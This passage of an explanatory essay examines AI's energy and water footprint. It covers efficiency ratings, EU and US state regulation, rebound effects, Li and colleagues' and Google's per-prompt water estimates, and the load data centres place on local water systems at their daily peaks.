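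A separate benchmark from the University of Michigan also found differences in energy use, by a factor of up to 300 between open models doing the same task, Michigan Engineering (2026) reports. It has the advantage of covering newer hardware, as the ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced tests on Nvidia's B200 cards as well as the H100.

### Could a star rating become a law?

AI Energy Score's documentation goes well beyond Strubell's advice to researchers. It suggests that governments begin with voluntary disclosure and gradually make it compulsory, perhaps with an independent body to monitor energy use. It also raises the possibility of a performance standard that would set a minimum efficiency rating for models that very many people use or that run around the clock.

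Stars are a poor basis for such a standard because they depend on which other models the team tested. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with reasoning off, used 18.42 Wh and has five stars, while Google's Gemma-2-2b used 18.64 Wh and has two. Phi belongs to the December group and Gemma to the February group, and the leaderboard still shows the old stars even though the documentation says each update recalibrates them. Phi's rating also depends on one inefficient IBM model that used 82 Wh, when nothing else in its group exceeded 35 Wh. Without that model, equal bands would give Phi three stars. A company could meet a legal minimum because a competitor had released a wasteful model. A limit in watt-hours for a defined task would avoid this, and the project already has the measurements to set one. The limit would still need to be paired with a quality test, since one of the five-star text models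 is distilgpt2, a tiny model from 2019 whose answers few people would find useful.

A harder problem is that closed models are largely absent from the ratings. The project offers their owners a sealed software package for running the test privately, but using it is voluntary. A rule for widely used models would most need to cover the ones behind the most popular chatbots, so compulsory disclosure would have to come first.

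Large customers can seek energy disclosure through their contracts without waiting for a law. The project provides a model clause that requires a supplier to give an AI Energy Score or equivalent, or else detailed energy figures, and lets the buyer treat a failure to disclose as a breach. The clause on improvement is weaker and requires only "commercially reasonable efforts". A government department or a big bank could probably insist on these terms, but a small firm buying a standard subscription could not.

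### What EU law asks for

Ebert and colleagues compared the law in eleven jurisdictions as of early 2026. Only the EU had binding rules on the energy use of individual AI models, and even those mostly left out inference.

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use and other indicators to an EU database, which publishes only aggregate figures. Two data centres could report identical emissions even if one runs efficient search software and the other runs reasoning models.

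The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models, to document the computation and energy used in training. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it requires documentation of computation but not energy. The information goes to authorities, who must keep it confidential. The Act has no requirements on the energy a model uses once people start asking it questions, an omission that *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) calls a "problematic loophole".

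A 2025 code of practice, which most large AI companies have signed, adds the amount of computation used for inference. But signing is voluntary, and a company can leave and show in another way that it complies with the Act. It would have a decent legal argument for doing so, because the passage the code relies on concerns only how a developer builds a model.

### From disclosure to a right to refuse

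Ebert and colleagues propose to close the gap by amending the AI Act. Companies would have to publish the energy and water their models use in inference and the regions where the computing takes place. They would report yearly totals for each system, along with the number of queries, the spread of energy use between queries and the share of answers that came from a stored copy. An auditor could use the detailed figures to check whether the totals were plausible. The EU's AI Office would enforce the duty, approved researchers would get access to data, and consumer groups could take action against companies that didn't comply.

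Companies are likely to object that this would expose trade secrets. The paper answers that too many unknown factors affect energy use for a rival to infer a model's design from it. That is convincing for energy per query, but less so for the number of queries, which would show competitors how much business a company does. The authors concede that providers may regard such figures as commercially sensitive.

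Their other proposals would let people permanently switch off AI summaries in a search engine, avoid "unnecessary" AI features in other software and always choose a "green" model. Reasoning would stay off until the user turned it on. The reasoning proposal is simple and targets a large, measured difference in energy use, but the others would be harder to apply. They acknowledge that necessary and unnecessary AI may become difficult to separate. They also define a green model as the best-rated one in the provider's own range, so a company whose models were all inefficient would comply by offering the least inefficient one.

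Luccioni founded an advisory firm in 2026, so she may benefit if more companies have to measure their AI. That is no reason to doubt the measurements, since anyone with the right hardware can repeat them for the open models.

### The rebound objection

Ratings and green models are meant to reduce the energy used per answer, but a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use, could undo their benefit. If the energy per answer halves and the number of requests grows by half, total energy use falls to 75% of what it was. If requests triple instead, it rises to 150%. Economists call the second outcome Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

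In "From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects" (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that better engineering alone cannot ensure a smaller footprint, because the footprint also depends on business incentives, regulation and social habits. This is a notable position for Strubell and Luccioni, whose earlier work heavily emphasized efficiency.

Reasoning models look especially prone to the effect because they can often improve an answer by computing for longer, whereas demand for many products levels off. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers would put even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency towards deeper reasoning and wider use. Companies also want to save energy to cut costs, but *Expert Assessment* warns that "Green AI" programmes driven by this motive may leave resource-intensive practices in place.

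Total energy use does not always rise as computing grows. Patterson and colleagues cite a study that found the world's data centres used only 6% more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Efficiency kept pace with demand for most of that decade. It no longer does, even though Google has reported a 33-fold cut in energy per typical prompt over a year, as quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026).

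To find out how much of the recent growth is a rebound, researchers would need to know how many requests each company handles and how that number changes when prices fall. Ebert and colleagues say the rebound is hard to prove because developers don't publish such totals. The yearly figures they propose would help settle the question, but star ratings would not, because they record only energy per task.

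## Water: Li and colleagues' estimates and the case for local rules

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. Most power stations also need water for cooling, so estimating AI's water use requires estimating its energy use. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre of water, counting both uses, for every 10 to 50 responses. The figure depends heavily on assumptions that people often omit when they repeat it. It describes a model from 2020, and most of the water evaporates at power stations, far from any data centre.

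### How cooling uses water

Operators cool a data centre in two stages. First, air or a sealed loop of liquid carries heat away from the chips without using up water. The building then has to release the heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates, and the rest flows back, cooler, to collect more heat. Salts build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain and replace it after three to ten rounds. About 80% of the water withdrawn evaporates. Operators often draw from the drinking-water supply because dirty water clogs pipes and breeds bacteria.

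Some data centres cool their servers with outside air and add water only in hot or very dry weather. Others use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and evaporate no water but need more electricity.

Coal, nuclear and many gas plants boil water to drive a turbine and then have to cool the steam. Older plants often pump river water through once and return it warm, so they withdraw a lot of water but consume little of it. Plants with cooling towers withdraw much less but evaporate more. Hydroelectric dams also consume water, because it evaporates from their reservoirs. Solar panels need water only for cleaning.

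### From 10 responses per half-litre to 70

Li and colleagues add the two kinds of water together:

water (litres) = server energy (kWh) × (on-site WUE + PUE × litres per kWh of electricity)

PUE appears in the second term because power stations must also supply the electricity for cooling and other overheads. For server energy, the team uses 0.004 kWh per response, based on OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 needed about 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages. A response here is 150 to 300 words long. Microsoft, whose data centres ran GPT-3, publishes PUE and WUE by location. With its American averages, the calculation is:

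0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169 litres

Li and colleagues estimate that each response consumes about 17 millilitres (mL) of water, or half a litre for every 30 responses. Of this, 2.2 mL evaporates at the data centre, and generating the electricity accounts for the other 87%. Using the same method, they estimate that training GPT-3 consumed 5.4 million litres, including 700,000 litres on site.

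| Location | On-site water per response (mL) | Water for electricity per response (mL) | Responses per half-litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 | 7.0 | 70 |
| US average | 2.2 | 14.7 | 30 |
| Arizona | 6.5 | 23.4 | 17 |
| Washington State | 3.8 | 43.7 | 10 |

Washington's total is so high because the state relies heavily on hydropower. It is debatable whether evaporation from reservoirs should count towards AI's water use, since a reservoir loses water whoever uses the electricity, and many also store water for farms. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, published in July 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, points out that some federal estimates leave out hydropower and put water consumption at fuel-burning and nuclear plants at about 1.8 litres per kWh. Using that value in the formula lowers the water use of an average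 American response from 17 mL to 10.5 mL.

### What the comparison with Denmark shows

Li and colleagues also project AI's worldwide water use in 2027, starting from another researcher's forecast that AI will use 85 to 134 TWh of electricity that year. They calculate that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water, more than four to six times what Denmark withdraws in a year. It would consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9% of the amount withdrawn.

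Over 97% of the withdrawal would take place at power stations, which return most of the water to its source. The comparison therefore gives little indication of how much AI would reduce the water left for other people. The team compared withdrawals because its source, the CIA's *World Factbook*, had no national figures for consumption.

Withdrawal can still do harm. ITIF cites research in which the water power stations discharged in summer was up to about 9°C warmer than the streams, which endangers fish. During a drought in 2007, Duke Energy had to cut output at two coal plants in North Carolina because the water they discharged was hotter than their permits allowed.

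### Google's five drops

In August 2025 Google published measurements from its own data centres in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 mL of water, or five drops. They calculated the water figure by multiplying the prompt's energy use, excluding overheads such as cooling, by Google's average water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.15 litres per kWh. The figure covers only water consumed at the data centre. They described it as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, including 50 mL from Li and colleagues.

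The 50 mL is about 190 times Google's figure, but much of the gap comes from how Google made the comparison. Fifty is the top of Li's range, close to the Washington State result and three times the American average of 17 mL. Google's figure also leaves out the water used to generate electricity. Adding it, at the American average of 3.142 litres per kWh, brings a Gemini prompt to about 1 mL, four times Google's figure. The American average for GPT-3 is still 17 times higher than that because GPT-3 uses more energy.

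Elsworth and colleagues report that Google cut the energy used by its median prompt 33-fold in the year ending in May 2025. The median prompt must therefore have used about 8 Wh at the start of that period, twice what Li and colleagues assumed for GPT-3. Li and colleagues' assumption was reasonable for its time but is far too high for an ordinary text prompt now.

Google's median also hardly reflects prompts that need much more energy, though they may account for a large part of the total. The company ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that handles the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. Google did not say how long the median prompt was.

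Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors, told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information" (Calma, *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*). Ren objected that Google had compared an on-site figure with the highest total in his study, as Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt* also reports. He is right about the comparison, but "hiding" goes too far, because Google states in its paper that it counts only cooling water. That choice is still hard to justify, since Google argues for comprehensive measurement in the same paper and includes power stations in its carbon figure.

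### Why cutting carbon can raise water use

Li and colleagues advise developers, cloud companies and researchers, but do not propose a law. They want developers to report water use in model cards, the documents that describe a model and often already list its carbon emissions. They also want companies to routinely report the water used to generate their electricity, as Meta already does. Finally, they call for research on the water used to make chips, which their GPT-3 estimate omits for lack of data.

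They also suggest choosing when and where to compute, for instance by training a model at midnight. Saving water this way can conflict with cutting carbon. Solar power is most plentiful around noon, so an operator trying to reduce emissions would "follow the sun", but cooling towers evaporate more water in the heat of the day. In UC Riverside (2023), Ren proposed storing solar energy and using it later. Choosing a location can involve a similar conflict, because hydropower emits little carbon but has a large water footprint. In Virginia, over five days in April 2022, the carbon and water intensity of the electricity supply were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. An operator there who scheduled computing to reduce one could not have relied on that schedule to reduce the other.

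Dry coolers save water on site but increase electricity use and, where fossil fuels supply the extra power, emissions. They seem unlikely to worsen the overall strain on water in most places, though Li and colleagues warn that they could. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Ren's group, cites a Nevada data centre with little evaporative cooling whose PUE was 6% to 10% higher than that of a sister site that relied on it. If the PUE would otherwise be 1.1, generating the extra electricity uses at most about 0.35 litres of water per kWh of server energy at the American average, while the data centre saves around a litre. The extra water use would roughly cancel out the saving only on a grid like Washington's.

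A more serious flaw in choosing a location by its total water footprint is that the total counts all water equally, even though water saved at a northern reservoir can't replace water taken from a desert city's supply. Moving work from Washington to Arizona would cut the total from 47.5 to 30 mL per response but increase the water taken on site from 3.8 to 6.5 mL. Some areas around Phoenix already restrict new building because they have no drinking water to spare.

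### Is the worry overstated?

In *The AI water issue is fake*, Andy Masley, a writer who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., argues that AI accounts for a tiny share of water use and that alarming articles have badly misled the public. According to his main figures, quoted in Willison (2025), American data centres, which mostly did work other than AI, used 760 to 950 million litres of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national consumption. A higher estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, would raise that share to about 0.5%.

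Masley makes a very strong case that individual users have little reason to give up chatbots to save water. He puts the average American's freshwater footprint at about 1,600 litres a day. Even at Li's 17 mL per response, someone would have to request about 94,000 responses a day to double that footprint. At 1 mL, it would take 1.6 million.

Masley also found a serious error in a well-known book by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao had written that a planned data centre near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. WIRED (2025) reports that she thanked Masley for pointing out a mistake over units, which had apparently made the figure a thousand times too high. Even after that correction, a single building could need roughly as much water as a whole town, and the local utility would have to plan for it.

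Masley accepts that individual data centres can strain local water supplies and need careful planning, but says the same is true of an electric car factory. The comparison is fair for yearly volume but weaker in other respects. Han and colleagues say data centres evaporate 70% to 90% of the water they take, whereas factories consume around 20% and return the rest. They also object to comparisons with hamburgers, whose water footprint is mostly rain that fell on crops, and with golf courses, which get little of their water from the drinking supply.

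### The hottest day of the year

Han and colleagues look at the days of highest demand rather than yearly totals. A utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants big enough for its busiest day, even if much of that capacity goes unused for months. Han and colleagues estimate that a data centre's peak daily demand is typically 3 to 10 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for a utility's other customers together.

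In West Des Moines, Iowa, billing records show that one data centre used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average month. The researchers multiply this by 1.5, a standard minimum allowance for differences between days, and estimate that use on the peak day was about 6.5 times the average. A planned site in Wisconsin has requested up to 2.6 million litres a day, 30 times its expected average of about 87,000. Because of the cold climate, it would need water for cooling for at most 480 hours a year. Its annual WUE would look excellent, but the town would still have to provide for the peak.

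The team estimates the national need by projecting average daily withdrawals to 2030 and multiplying them by 4.5. If data centres keep using as much water per kWh as in 2024, they will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new capacity. New York City's average supply is about 3.8 billion litres a day. The team values this capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, or $2 billion to $24 billion if water use per kWh falls by 10% a year. Danelski, writing for the University of California, gives the range as $10 billion to $58 billion, which omits the cheaper scenarios.

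These totals are rough. The multiplier of 4.5 comes from an estimated ratio of about 3.6 in Northern Virginia plus a 25% reserve. Utilities already have some of the capacity, so they would not have to build all of it. The estimate could also be too high if waterless cooling spreads quickly. ITIF notes that Nvidia's Rubin systems can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C, which dry coolers can handle even in fairly hot climates, and that Microsoft has introduced designs that consume no cooling water. Han and colleagues reply that some operators choose dry cooling because the local utility has no water available, and the grid then has to carry the extra load in summer.

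The local evidence is more persuasive than the national total. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 23 million litres of water a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "We just don't have the water." In Lebanon, Indiana, a new Meta data centre may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when the utility expects to deliver the full 30 million litres a day it has promised.

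Han and colleagues want each site to report its peak daily water use, along with a "peak WUE", the highest daily ratio of water consumed to computing energy. They also want companies to help pay for local waterworks and to become "Pipe Neutral" by adding as much capacity as they take. They score this as:

(capacity added − capacity allocated to the data centre) ÷ capacity the community has available

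Suppose a town can spare 8 million litres a day and allocates 6 million to a data centre. If the company adds 2 million, the score is −0.5 and the town loses half its spare capacity. If it adds 6 million, the score is zero and the town can still grow. The paper presents the idea as a voluntary commitment, but it could easily become a permit condition. Ren also proposed the idea to Vermont legislators in February 2026, in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*. Adding capacity would not create more water, however, so a town that depends on a shrinking reservoir could have plenty of capacity and still run short.

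The team's last proposal eases the old conflict over solar power. Operators would use evaporative cooling when the grid is short of power and dry cooling when the water system is under strain, running the dry coolers on surplus solar power at midday. This would be harder on a hot evening, when solar output has fallen and the grid and water system may both be near their limits.

### What states could require

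ITIF is more enthusiastic about data centres than Ren's group is, but it wants firmer rules. It argues that states should set them because the same volume of water matters far more in Arizona than in Pennsylvania, and it opposes a national ban on using water for cooling. Its main proposals are:

- Every data centre above about one megawatt would report its withdrawals, consumption, water sources and peak daily use, with independent audits and no blanket confidentiality. It would count water for electricity separately.
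- States would limit water consumption per unit of computing energy according to climate and size, and tighten the limits every three to five years in areas under high water stress.
- Large sites would need plans for cutting their water use in a drought.
- Energy and water regulators would review large projects together.

Both groups want sites to disclose peak use. But ITIF does not ask developers to replace the capacity they take, and its efficiency limit would do little to reduce peaks. The Wisconsin site could easily meet a yearly limit and still need 30 times its average supply on a hot day. The drought plans would help on such days if they also applied during short heatwaves.

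Illinois's S.B. 2181 requires data centres to report their energy and water use every year, according to ITIF, which criticises the law's high thresholds and low penalties. Legislators in Virginia, New Jersey and California passed reporting bills, but their governors vetoed them. A policy article from Caltech says many state bills leave it unclear whether the reported information would help a community judge if its water system can support a proposed site. An annual total, for example, would not have shown West Des Moines its summer peaks in water use.

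In 2025 Minnesota went beyond reporting rules and passed H.F. 16, which ITIF calls the first state law to set a formal water-permitting requirement for large data centres. The Department of Natural Resources must evaluate each project before the developer applies for a permit, consider ways to save water, and ensure that the project protects public health and water resources. Projects in areas with scarcer water face closer scrutiny and stricter conditions. Because the evaluation happens before the developer commits to a site, the developer can still change the cooling design or build elsewhere if water is short.
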